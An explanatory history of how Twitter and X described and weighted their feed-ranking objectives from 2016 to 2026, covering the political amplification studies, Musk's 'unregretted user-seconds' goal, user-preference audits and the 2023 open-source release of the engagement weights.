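# What Twitter and X have said their feed ranking optimises, 2016 to 2026

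## 2016 to 2021: Twitter begins ranking tweets and measures the political effect

Twitter is a social network where people publish short posts, or tweets, and follow the accounts whose posts they want to read. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 and renamed it X in 2023. Users spend most of their time in a single scrolling feed, which the company called the Home timeline until January 2023 and now calls For You. Until 2016, this feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first, with no ranking score.

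A ranked feed works differently. Each time a user opens the app, the software gathers the posts it could show, computes a number for each one (the ranking score) and sorts by it. In the common design the score rests on predicted engagement. Engagement means recorded actions on a post, such as liking, replying, reposting, clicking or simply lingering on it. A statistical model, trained on what users did in the past, estimates the probability that this viewer will take each action on this post. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed number, the weight of that action, and adds up the products:

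$$\text{score} = w_{\text{like}}\,P(\text{like}) + w_{\text{reply}}\,P(\text{reply}) + \dots$$

If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, against 4% and 3% for post B, the ranking depends on how much each action counts. When a like and a reply each have a weight of 1, the weighted sums are 0.11 for A and 0.07 for B, so A ranks higher. If the weight of a reply is raised to 10, the same predictions give A 0.20 and B 0.34, so B ranks higher. People at the company choose the weights and so decide what the feed is for. Twitter's weights became public only in 2023, so for the first seven years outsiders had to rely mostly on Twitter's own descriptions of what it ranked by.

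### The "best" tweets

In early February 2016 BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter was about to give up strict chronological order, and users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. Jack Dorsey, then chief executive, replied on 6 February, "We never planned to reorder timelines next week" (quoted in *Entrepreneur* by Okyle, 2016). In another post that day, he said he loved "real-time" and promised to make Twitter feel "more, not less, live" (Fortune, 2016). Twitter announced the reordering on 10 February, within the week his denial covered. The denial was true only in the sense that the new order applied at first only to users who opted in.

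Users opted in to ranking with a setting that read "Show me the best Tweets first". In the announcement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Twitter launches new Timeline Feature*, senior engineering manager Mike Jahr described the best tweets as those "you're most likely to care about". Software cannot directly measure how much someone cares about a tweet, so a feature like this needs a proxy. Twitter named interaction as its signal, and Okyle reported that the tweets at the top came from the accounts a user interacted with most. Twitter also used activity as early evidence of success. The Christian Science Monitor's *To keep the network growing, Twitter revamps people's timelines* quoted the company as saying that people with the feature "tend to Retweet and Tweet more".

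The change affected only the top of the feed. When a user returned after a while away, Twitter moved a batch of older tweets there, about a dozen on average according to Saudi Gazette's *What you need to know about Twitter's algorithmic timeline*. The batch still ran newest first, and the feed below it did not change. Defenders of a filtered feed argued, according to Fortune, that newcomers take a long time to find accounts worth following and that anyone who follows more than a handful of people misses plenty of tweets anyway.

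The ranking was opt-in at first, but BuzzFeed News' *Twitter Confirms* reported at the launch that Twitter would turn it on for everyone within weeks and let users turn it off. Slate's *Twitter's New Order* (2017) reported that a year later, fewer than 2% of users had opted out. This is weak evidence that people liked the ranking, because people seldom switch off something they haven't noticed, and Slate also described effects so subtle that casual users hardly noticed them.

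### What the score predicted

The Slate report, by the journalist Will Oremus, was the first public look at how the ranking worked. The software gave every recent tweet from the accounts a user followed a "relevance score". A spokesperson said it used thousands of signals and named a few. Some concerned the tweet, such as its age, attachments, retweets, clicks and favourites (as likes were then known), and how these compared with the same author's other tweets. Others concerned the viewer's history with the author. Dwell time, or how long a viewer stays on a post, was already a signal. Twitter's example was a San Francisco Bay Area resident who never likes the local railway's posts but stops scrolling to read its service updates. The software could learn from those pauses and show her a notable update at commuting time.

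Deepak Rao, the product manager for the Home timeline, told Slate that its function was "helping users to stay informed with what's going on in the world". But his evidence that it worked was about engagement. "Every possible engagement and attention metric went up", he said, though Twitter would not disclose by how much. Rao's team knew that engagement could rise without users being better informed, and it ran surveys to tell "salad" (the railway updates) from "doughnuts" (a rousing political post that flatters what the reader already thinks). But Rao presented the surveys as a complement to data on users' behaviour, which his team tracked in dozens of experiments each month.

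Twitter's engineers gave a more technical description later in 2017, when they explained their move to deep neural networks. Twitter wrote that the score predicts how "interesting and engaging" a tweet would be to a particular user. The engineers first tested a new model's accuracy on recorded data by checking that it gave engaging tweets a high score. They then ran an A/B test, in which one group of users gets the new model and another keeps the old one, and compared figures such as engagements per user or total time on Twitter. Of the two qualities in Twitter's description, they measured only whether tweets were engaging. Twitter said the test figures related to "usage and enjoyment", but both of its examples measure usage.

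On 1 March 2018, Dorsey began to describe Twitter's goal in terms of health. In posts that Fortune (2018) reported, he admitted that Twitter had not foreseen the harm its service could do and committed the company to the "collective health, openness, and civility of public conversation". Twitter did not yet have a measure of that health, and it invited outside experts to propose some.

A year later, Twitter's definition of the score included health. In *Ranking Tweets with TensorFlow*, a post on Google's TensorFlow blog, Zhuang, Thiagarajan and Sweeney (2019) defined a tweet's relevance by several factors, including how likely a user was to engage with it and how likely it was to "encourage healthy public conversation". Twitter trained models to predict different kinds of engagement, and the engineers expected each kind to need its own model design because some were much rarer than others,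 as back-and-forth conversations are compared with likes. The post gave no such detail about health. Perhaps back-and-forth conversations were meant to stand in for it, but the post did not make that connection, and such conversations can also be hostile.

They did write that both user surveys and metrics showed people were more satisfied with a ranked timeline, but they gave no figures. In *Losing control*, Kufluk (2019), writing from inside the company, summarised months of testing by how much people used Twitter: with the ranked timeline they "like more tweets, read more tweets, and use Twitter more". A new control that let users switch the Home timeline to the latest tweets prompted the post.

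### The experiment on political amplification

*Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, examined whether the ranked feed favoured one political side. Most of the team worked for Twitter. The supplement to the preprint contains the plainest account of the score. In it, Huszár and colleagues wrote that the ranking used deep learning models that Twitter had trained to predict likes, retweets, replies and other engagements. Their description also includes hand-written rules and further models that influenced the final order, but does not mention healthy conversation.

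The study was possible because Twitter, for business reasons, withheld the ranked timeline from a random 1% of accounts when it introduced the feature in 2016. These control accounts kept a chronological feed and served as a baseline for judging later improvements. A random 4% of accounts formed the treatment group and got the ranked feed like everyone else. By 5 June 2020 the control group held 11,617,373 accounts and the treatment group 46,470,596. Many were dormant, and about 7 million of the 58 million logged in on a given day. Treatment users could choose "latest Tweets first", though only in the phone apps, and the setting went back to "top Tweets first" after a period of inactivity. The researchers still counted people who had switched as part of the treatment group.

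Algorithmic amplification is how much further a post travels in the ranked feed than in a chronological one. To measure it, Huszár and colleagues took a set of tweets *T*, for instance everything a party's legislators posted, and counted the accounts in each group that encountered at least one of them on a given day. An encounter meant that at least half of the tweet's area stayed on the screen for half a second. Because the treatment group is four times as large as the control group, they multiplied the control count by four:

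$$a(T) = \left(\frac{\text{treatment accounts reached by } T}{4 \times \text{control accounts reached by } T} - 1\right) \times 100\%$$

The full formula adds a small constant to the numerator and denominator, which keeps the ratio defined when the tweets reach nobody in the control group. If a party's tweets reach 1,000 control accounts in a day, they would reach 4,000 treatment accounts with no amplification, and *a* would be 0%. If they reach 6,000 treatment accounts instead, the ratio is 1.5 and the amplification is 50%. At 100%, the ranked feed doubles the party's audience. The measure counts each user once, whether they saw one of the party's tweets or thirty.

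The researchers applied this to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany, from 1 April to 15 August 2020, and counted only readers in the legislator's own country. Ranking increased the reach of every major party, but in six of the seven countries the largest mainstream party of the right gained significantly more than its counterpart on the left. In Germany the difference was not significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Liberals gained 43% and the Conservatives 167%, and in the United Kingdom, where Labour gained 112% and the Conservatives 176%. The pattern held when the researchers excluded prime ministers and other senior officials. Holding office did not explain it either, since the British Conservatives were in government and the Canadian Conservatives were in opposition.

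When the researchers computed amplification separately for each politician, they found no significant association with party. Individual figures ranged from below zero to 400% within the same party. This is compatible with the party-level gap because politicians' audiences overlap. If two politicians each reach 1,000 control accounts and 6,000 treatment accounts, each has an amplification of 50%. If their audiences are entirely separate in both groups, together they reach 2,000 and 12,000, and their combined amplification is also 50%. But if the same 1,000 people see both of them in the chronological feed, while the ranked feed shows each to a different 6,000, the pair reaches 1,000 and 12,000, and its amplification is 200%. The party-level gap therefore reflects how widely a party's tweets spread collectively, and does not mean that a typical Conservative MP got a bigger boost than a typical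 Labour one.

For American news, the researchers looked at tweets, by anyone, that linked to articles from rated outlets. They used ratings from both AllSides and Ad Fontes Media because colleagues at Twitter had objected to relying on one scheme. The AllSides ratings covered about 100 million tweets and 6.2 million articles. By those ratings, the ranking amplified partisan sources more than centrist ones, and the partisan right marginally more than the partisan left, which gained 12%. By the Ad Fontes ratings, the partisan left had an unusually low gain of 10.5%, and the other categories differed little, except that neutral sources gained significantly less. The news result is much weaker than the one for legislators, and it depends on which ratings are used, because Ad Fontes tends to rate left-leaning publications as more neutral than AllSides does. Individual outlets also differed from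 their categories. Fox News was amplified more than its category, and Breitbart, which is further to the right, was amplified less.

Huszár and colleagues found that the ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than mainstream parties in the same countries. The far-left and far-right parties included Vox in Spain, Die Linke and the AfD in Germany, and La France Insoumise and the Rassemblement National in France. The finding did not support many critics' expectation that recommendation systems would benefit extremists most. It covers only elected legislators, so it does not show how much the ranking amplified extreme content from other accounts.

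### Why the right gained more

The random assignment makes it hard to doubt that the ranked feed changed users' exposure, but the size of the change is less certain. Users in the control group follow people with ranked feeds, who retweet things the ranking showed them, so some of the ranking's influence reaches the chronological feeds. The researchers expected this to shrink the gap between the groups and make their figures understate the effect. Twitter had also used the same two groups for years to tune its ranking, so the experiment had helped shape the ranking it measured. The ranked feed also inserted tweets from accounts the user did not follow, often because someone the user did follow had liked them, and the amplification ratio combines the effect of these insertions with the effect of reordering. The study did not measure how the extra exposure affected anyone's political opinions,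 which Germain Gauthier and colleagues examined in a 2023 experiment on X's feed.

The design's main limitation is that it cannot explain the gap. Comparing feeds with and without ranking shows the effect of the whole system, but not which part of it causes the gap. Huszár and colleagues suggested that differences in how parties use Twitter might be one explanation, but left the mechanism to later research.

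Twitter took the same position when it announced the results in October 2021. It wrote that it had identified what was happening, but that finding out why was "a significantly more difficult question", which called for "root cause analysis". It said amplification would be a problem if the preferential treatment came from how the algorithm was built rather than from how people interacted with it. Those causes are hard to separate in a feed of this kind, because Twitter built the models to predict interactions and ranked tweets partly by those predictions. If a party's tweets provoke more reactions, they will rank higher both because users react to them and because engineers made reactions the target.

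Within days, researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics suggested how this might favour the right. In *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021), they reported that users "ratio" conservative politicians more often, meaning that a tweet draws many more replies than likes, usually a sign of disapproval. A ranking system that predicts replies and counts them in a tweet's favour would promote such tweets even if the replies were hostile. This explanation fits what Twitter had disclosed about its ranking targets, but it was still a conjecture, since a higher rate of hostile replies does not show how the ranking treated them.

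*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* used data from volunteers and found that amplification depended on the viewer's politics, which suggests the ranking did not favour the same side for everyone. For 51 far-left participants, amplification was 21.8% for far-left accounts they followed and −11.2% for right-leaning accounts, although the second figure's margin of error includes zero. Ranking by a person's past engagement would be expected to produce this pattern. Oremus noticed something similar in 2017, when he deliberately followed conservative pundits and read their tweets but rarely clicked on anything, and they almost never appeared among his top tweets. One party can still have a national advantage, because the amplification ratio sums over all readers.

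The most direct attempt to explain why right-leaning accounts gained more from ranking uses feeds from February 2023, after Musk's purchase. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) had recorded the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 American users at the same moment. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) used these data to match 188 right-leaning participants with 188 left-leaning ones, and again found that right-leaning accounts gained exposure in the ranked feed. They then fitted a regression on 2,667 accounts to predict the change in how many participants saw each account. Once they controlled for posting style, verification and whether Musk had replied to or retweeted the account, a right-wing leaning no longer predicted any gain.

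Musk's attention did predict a gain, and so did "agitating" tweets, which the researchers defined as tweets that stir controversy or conflict. Such tweets made up 30% of the average right-leaning account's output in the sample, compared with 22% for left-leaning and 12% for neutral accounts. Musk had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as expected by chance. The link with agitating tweets suggests engagement prediction played a part, because conflict draws replies. But this evidence is a correlation, and it relies on labels from a language model that the researchers checked against one author's reading of 200 tweets. Even with the controls, left-leaning accounts lost exposure relative to neutral ones.

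Agitation might explain what Huszár and colleagues found, but Musk's attention as owner cannot, because he did not own Twitter in 2020. Testing the agitation explanation would require the tweet-level records behind the 2020 figures, and Twitter offered outside researchers only aggregates.

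## 2022 to 2025: Musk's goal of "unregretted user-seconds" and the studies that test it

On 30 December 2022, two months after buying Twitter, Elon Musk posted that "New Twitter will strive to optimize unregretted user-minutes" (LatestLY, 2022). He later said "user-seconds", but both terms meant time on the platform that users do not afterwards wish they had spent differently. One follower guessed from the post that he wanted less mindless scrolling, and another that he wanted everyone addicted.

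Musk based his argument for the goal on complaints about TikTok. According to Gizmodo's *No Regrets*, he said that December that many people had told him they spent two hours on the app and regretted it. A company that looks only at total time would count those two hours as a success. Musk wanted Twitter to exclude regretted time and bot activity, and to optimise for "unregretted true human user minutes".

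When Musk spoke to investors, he talked about users' time without specifying that it should be "unregretted". At a Morgan Stanley conference on 7 March 2023, he said that people spent 120 to 130 million hours a day on Twitter and that the company earned only five or six cents per hour. He thought it could earn 15 or 20 cents, perhaps 25. His figures imply revenue of $6 million to $8 million a day, rising to at least $30 million at the top rate. Robison (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to monetize 'human attention per day'*, reported these figures but no mention of regret. Twitter earns the same advertising revenue from an hour of use whether or not the user later regrets it, unless the regret keeps the user away.

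A month later Musk told a conference of advertisers that Twitter was optimising to "maximize the unregretted user time", not the number of users. On 7 May he polled users on how their feed compared with six months earlier, explaining that Twitter was trying to make it "as compelling as possible (maximize unregretted user minutes)". Gizmodo reported that 49.5% answered "better", 15.9% "same" and 38.2% "worse". These add up to 103.6%, so at least one figure is wrong. Even correct figures would be weak evidence about regret, because the voters chose themselves and people may regret time spent on a compelling feed. At a Paris conference in June, Musk said he believed most regular users would say their experience had improved (Berthelot, 2023, *Elon Musk says 'corrosive' Twitter is improving for most users*).

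In January 2024 Musk posted a chart of total time on X, showing a seven-day average of 360.7 billion "user seconds", and called it "incredible usage growth". That is about 100 million hours, less than the daily figure he had given ten months before, though the two may not cover the same thing because he described the new measure as time in the Android and iPhone apps. *Elon Musk's new 'user seconds' metric is another curious chapter* (Robison, 2024) reported that Musk chose the measure because he considered seconds the "hardest to game". A bot that stays logged in counts as an active user but, according to a source at X, does not inflate the seconds. Robison found the measure vague and hard to compare with other platforms, which do not report it.

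In a post that Social Media Today dated 4 January 2025, Musk promised a change to the algorithm that would promote "informational/entertaining content", and repeated that the goal was to maximise unregretted user-seconds. He said too much negativity was being pushed that "technically grows user time, but not unregretted user time". The post was his most specific statement of the goal and amounted to an admission that X's feed was missing it, but he gave no figures for either kind of time. A week before the post, according to MediaPost's *Musk Pushes Positive, Entertaining Content In X Algorithm 'Tweak'*, he had asked users to post more positive content. In October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), he described new models that would better predict viewing time and completed reading, both of which X can record directly, unlike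 regret.

### What the goal would have to measure

Musk's statements contain no formula, but the natural reading is simple. If a user spends *t* seconds on a post and has a probability *r* of regretting them, the two quantities are

$$\text{total time} = \sum_i t_i \qquad\qquad \text{unregretted time} = \sum_i t_i\,(1 - r_i)$$

where the sums run over all the posts the user sees. Suppose X tests three versions of the feed on similar users and somehow learns how much of the time they regret:

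| Feed | Total minutes | Regretted | Unregretted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 45 | 5 | 40 |
| C | 120 | 75 | 45 |

Feed A gets more total time than B but less unregretted time, which is the difference Musk had in mind with TikTok. Feed C gets the most of both, even though its users regret well over an hour. In Musk's wording, a regretted minute counts as zero, though it might be expected to count against the feed. A company that took the goal literally could therefore still gain by making its product more absorbing, as long as users didn't regret all of the extra time. If X subtracted regretted minutes from unregretted ones, B would score 35, A zero and C −30.

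Ravi Iyer, a former Facebook data scientist, argued in an essay that Gizmodo quoted that the standard is too low. He said a platform that wants people to spend their time well has to find and magnify explicitly positive experiences, which is much harder than making content people do not regret.

The larger difficulty is measuring *r*. X's servers can log time, but the company has to ask users about regret or infer it from something else. If it asks, it has to choose when, since a user may feel differently the next morning than when closing the app, and only a small share of users will answer. But a platform can survey some users about some posts, train a model to predict the answers, and use the predictions in its ranking score as it uses predicted likes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* describes a workshop at which 18 experts on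 seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already do this, and that it can make users more likely to stay. Twitter was running its own surveys by 2017.

None of Musk's statements came with a method of this kind. Gogarty and Seavey (2023) made this point in *Elon Musk promised to "optimize unregretted user-minutes" on Twitter*, published by Media Matters, a progressive watchdog group, the day after the poll. They wrote that Musk had called unregretted user-minutes "the metric that matters most", but that it was unclear how he measured it or what it meant. They also argued that he was failing by his own standard. After a gunman killed at least eight people at an outlet mall in Allen, Texas, on 6 May, users complained of graphic pictures of the victims in their For You feeds. Those complaints are good evidence that some people saw things they did not want to, but they cannot show whether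 unregretted time rose or fell across the platform. Musk's claims of progress cannot show this either, because he gave no measure.

Researchers with ties to Twitter had already tried to infer what users value from what they do. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treated value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each recommendation and estimated its probability from all the user's actions together. The method needed one action whose meaning they could assume, and they chose a click on "See less often", assuming that nobody clicks it on something they value. They also drew up a map of which actions depend on which. They tested the method on three days of Twitter's push notifications, not on the feed. They started with a probability of 0.5 that the user valued a notification. A click on the notification raised that to 0.65, and a reply raised it to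 0.93. A long stay in the app afterwards raised it to 0.91 if the user had opened the notification from the phone's home screen, but only to 0.64 if they had clicked it inside the app, where they were already spending time. The results also depend heavily on the map. When the researchers left out the fact that people tend to open a notification before they click "See less often", a click on the notification appeared to lower the probability to 0.32. They checked that the estimates came out in a sensible order, but not whether they matched what users say in surveys.

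### Ranked tweets and wanted tweets

Three outside studies offer indirect evidence about the goal, because each compares the ranked feed with something users said about themselves. No outside study has X's data on the time users spend or measures regret directly.

The audit of 806 American users in February 2023 used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts they followed, hiding the page while it did so. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. For each tweet, they said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like that author's. The second answer is their stated preference, which is different from regret, but people who spend time on tweets they say they don't want may plausibly regret it.

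Overall, participants wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings varied in the chronological feed. But they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 SD. Ranking increased time on the platform, as Twitter's own tests had found, but barely increased how much people wanted the tweets they saw.

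The ratings suggest why, since ranked tweets expressed more anger than chronological ones (by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 SD each), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. This fits Musk's later remark that negativity adds time without adding unregretted time, though imperfectly, because readers of the ranked tweets also reported feeling a little happier (by 0.12 SD), as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious.

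The researchers then built a third feed from the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated. They scored each tweet 1, 0 or −1 for "yes", "indifferent" or "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed contained less anger and partisan hostility than the ranked feed and made people happier. But nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so people apparently want less hostility when it is aimed at them. When the researchers broke ties between equally scored tweets by choosing the less hostile ones instead of choosing at random, they greatly reduced hostility without tilting the feed further towards the reader's own side.

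The audit had only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking, so it gives only a rough idea of what such a feed might look like. Its sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. It covered a single point in time, only weeks after Musk announced his goal, so it describes the feed he inherited as much as any he had made. The audit found that left-leaning and right-leaning users both got more partisan and more hostile tweets. This bears on the political gap that Huszár and colleagues found in 2020, because it strengthens the case that conflict is part of what the ranking rewards.

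### Seven weeks on one feed or the other

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested how using the ranked feed over time affects people, which the audit could not show. In a randomised experiment run without X's help in the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American users recruited through the polling company YouGov to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 76% had already been using the ranked feed, which is X's default, and 24% the chronological one, so the experiment could test the effects of both switching the ranking on and switching it off. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time.

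Switching on the ranked feed increased use of X. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 82% of those moved to the ranked one used X at least as much as before, against 77% of those who stayed on the chronological one. A combined index of engagement rose by 0.14 SD. The researchers also asked about life satisfaction and found no significant effect in either direction. This is the experiment's most relevant result for Musk's goal, but it is indirect, because people can be glad of an hour on X or regret it without any change in how satisfied they are with their lives. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the added use people were glad of.

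The main finding was that people who switched to the ranked feed moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of policy priorities and current events. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party identification and feelings towards the two parties did not change. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect on people's views.

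Gauthier and colleagues compared the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred participants. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts went from 32.0% to 33.0%. The ranked feed still contained more liberal than conservative posts, but ranking raised the conservative share much more. News organisations' share of posts fell most, from 26.7% to 11.3%, while the shares of political activists and entertainment accounts rose. Participants moved to the ranked feed by the experiment began to follow more conservative activists.

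Those follows may explain why switching the ranking off had no effect. Someone who has followed an account because the ranking showed it keeps seeing its posts in the chronological feed. The follows may also count in the ranking's favour, since users who keep following an account have not rejected it, although people often leave such lists alone out of inertia. Another possible explanation for the difference between switching the ranking on and switching it off is that participants had chosen their original feeds, and those who had sought out the chronological one may react differently to a change. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits did not remove the difference, but the researchers could not rule out unrecorded traits such as personality.

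The content tilts in the same direction that Huszár and colleagues measured in 2020, so the tilt predates Musk's ownership, even if its causes in 2023 were partly new. The comparison is loose because the earlier result concerned the reach of legislators, while this one covers posts from all kinds of accounts. The experiment adds evidence that the ranked feed can change opinions as well as exposure.

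### Users' values and the feed's

The most recent of the three studies used feeds from September and October 2024, still before the change Musk promised in January 2025. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a scale that psychologists have tested across cultures to ask 715 American users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed. The researchers then ranked the values by how much each made a post more likely to appear in the For You feed, and compared this ranking with the person's own using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other.

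The values expressed in posts from followed accounts correlated moderately with users' own values, at 0.30 on average. The values that the ranking amplified correlated negatively with users' values, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive. The ranking gave the largest boost to posts about tradition, security and following rules, and made posts about caring for others less prominent. This partisan difference is consistent with the conservative tilt in the 2023 experiment, though a post about tradition is not necessarily partisan.

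A user's values are a less direct measure of regret than their answer to a question about a tweet, because a user who rates tradition low may still enjoy an argument about it. When asked which values they thought the ranking favoured, users from both parties described a feed closer to their own values than the one they had. If people misjudge their feed in this way, they may also be too generous when a survey asks whether their time was well spent.

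The study also examined which actions might lead the ranking to work against users' values. Likes and reposts matched those values in both parties, so most deliberate approval was an accurate signal for X. Replies matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). This complicates the earlier work on notifications, which treated a reply as strong evidence of value. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's own article on the research, overstates the findings by reporting that users engage more with content they disagree with. In the paper, that is at most true of replies, which made up 6.8% of the recorded actions.

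Replies could still have a disproportionate effect on ranking, because the code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues hypothesise a loop in which Democrats reply to posts that offend them, the model then predicts more replies to such posts, and the feed shows them more of these posts. Their records of individual behaviour cover only 961 labelled actions by 149 people on one day, too few to settle the question. Nobody has yet tested the loop by changing the weight given to replies and measuring the effect on the feed.

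## 2023: the published code and the dispute over its engagement weights

On 31 March 2023, Twitter published much of the code behind the For You feed in two repositories on GitHub. In a post that day, which the blog Gorilla Sun reproduced, Musk wrote that the "acid test" for the release was whether independent third parties could determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

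In an engineering post published with the code, Twitter wrote that the goal of the For You feed was "to serve you relevant Tweets". It described a neural network trained "to optimize for positive engagement", such as likes, retweets and replies, and treated the network's output as a prediction of relevance. In 2019, Twitter's engineers had counted healthy conversation as part of relevance. In its 2023 description of the ranking, Twitter mentioned neither healthy conversation nor Musk's goal of unregretted time.

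### From 1,500 candidates to a feed

Users posted roughly 500 million tweets a day, too many to score for every viewer, so the software first picked about 1,500 candidates each time someone opened the feed. On average, half of the tweets in the finished feed came from accounts the viewer followed and half from other accounts.

Twitter used a simple statistical model called the light ranker to choose among tweets from followed accounts. The main factor was how likely the viewer and the author were to interact. The software found tweets from other accounts partly by collecting those that people the viewer followed had engaged with. It also sorted users into about 145,000 overlapping communities and selected tweets that were popular in the viewer's communities.

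The Heavy Ranker, a neural network with about 48 million parameters, then scored the candidates. It used thousands of inputs to estimate how likely the viewer was to take each of ten actions on each tweet. The software combined these ten probabilities into a single ranking score.

*Awesome Twitter Algo*, an annotated guide to the release by Brigadir and Boykis, describes several adjustments that followed. Tweets from accounts the viewer did not follow kept 75% of their score. To stop one author from filling the feed, the code reduced the score of an author's second tweet to 62.5% and of a third to 44%, with a floor of 25%. Filters removed tweets from accounts the viewer had blocked or muted, and tweets by strangers with no link to anyone the viewer followed. The software then mixed in advertisements and sent the feed to the viewer's device. Twitter ran this process about 5 billion times a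 day, in under 1.5 seconds on average.

If an author paid for Twitter Blue, the company's subscription, the code multiplied the scores of their tweets by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. Twitter's engineering post did not list this adjustment.

### The weights

Before those adjustments, the score was the weighted sum described at the start,

$$S = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

with $p_k$ for the predicted probability of action $k$ and $w_k$ for its weight. Twitter listed the weights in the README, an explanatory file that accompanied the Heavy Ranker. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reproduced the revised list:

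| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like the tweet | 0.5 |
| Repost (retweet) it | 1 |
| Reply to it | 13.5 |
| Reply to it, and the author engages with the reply | 75 |
| Open the author's profile and like or reply to a tweet | 12 |
| Open the tweet's conversation and like or reply to a tweet | 11 |
| Open the conversation and stay at least two minutes | 10 |
| Watch at least half of a video | 0.005 |
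| Give negative feedback ("show less often", mute or block) | −74 |
| Report the tweet | −369 |

Twitter changed the file within days of the release. In the first version, which Brigadir and Boykis copied into their guide, a reply had a weight of 27 and a two-minute stay had a weight of 11. The other weights did not change. The figure "27 times" is confusing because a reply was worth 27 reposts (or 54 likes) in the first version and 27 likes (or 13.5 reposts) in the revised one.

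Suppose a viewer has a 20% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 5% and 10%. With the revised weights and no other predicted actions, the scores are

$$S_A = 0.20 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 13.5 = 0.235$$

$$S_B = 0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.10 \times 13.5 = 1.375$$

B ranks well ahead, although the viewer is four times as likely to like A. If the viewer also has a 1% chance of giving negative feedback on B, its score drops by 0.74 to 0.635, still ahead of A. B would fall behind if that chance were about 1.6%, or if the chance of a report were about 0.31%. The Blue multiplier could also reverse the order. If A's author subscribed and the viewer followed that author, A's score would rise to 0.94, ahead of B's 0.635.

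The weights multiply probabilities, not counts of actions, so a tweet with a thousand replies does not gain 13,500 points. Its existing replies affect the score only by changing the prediction of what the next viewer will do. That effect can be large, because data on early reactions come to dominate the prediction as they accumulate, as Messing (2023) explained in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*. A large weight does not always mean a large effect. In post A, the chance of a like contributes 0.1 and the chance of a reply contributes 0.135, although a reply has 27 times the weight. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of a report would subtract only 0.037.

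### What outsiders could learn from the release

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Twitter used a standard engagement prediction algorithm, like those on most major platforms. He thought the list of weights was the most important disclosure, because no major social media platform had published its engagement formula before. Twitter had to publish the weights separately from the code, because it stored them separately so that engineers could adjust them often. It halved the weight of a reply, for example, without changing the ranking method.

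The release did not include the trained models or the data on users' behaviour used to train them. Narayanan argued that without these, nobody outside Twitter could work out why it had recommended a particular tweet to a particular person, or why certain kinds of content tended to spread. He accepted that Twitter could not publish them without violating users' privacy. Twitter also withheld most of the code for detecting tweets that broke its rules, on the grounds that people could use it to evade detection. Narayanan considered this a significant gap, because platforms increasingly reduce the reach of borderline posts without telling anyone.

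The published code shows the multiplier for Blue subscribers, but not how many more people saw their tweets because of it. Narayanan warned that a doubled score does not necessarily mean doubled reach. A higher score may move a tweet up by one place or by fifty, depending on what it competes with, and the reactions it gets there affect later predictions. Only an experiment could measure the effect on reach, and Twitter did not publish one.

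Sol Messing, whose analysis New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics republished, found no sign that the code was fake but described it as "highly redacted". Much of the code and many of the models for finding candidate tweets outside the viewer's network were missing, so outsiders could not tell which tweets reached the Heavy Ranker. Messing added that even the full system would need outside audits, because it works differently for each user. Twitter had just made such audits much harder by raising the price of the necessary data to about $500,000 a year.

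Robison (2023), in *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’ and akin to misinformation*, quoted a former Twitter executive who called any release without the data "completely dishonest". Anil Dash, chief executive of the software company Glitch, called the release "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo". According to Social Media Today, Twitter had said that it was not releasing its training data or trained models, so the charge of dishonesty goes too far if it means that Twitter hid the omission. But Twitter also advertised "full transparency", and Musk's own test was whether outsiders could predict what users would see. The release failed that test because outsiders could not calculate the probabilities in the formula without the trained models.

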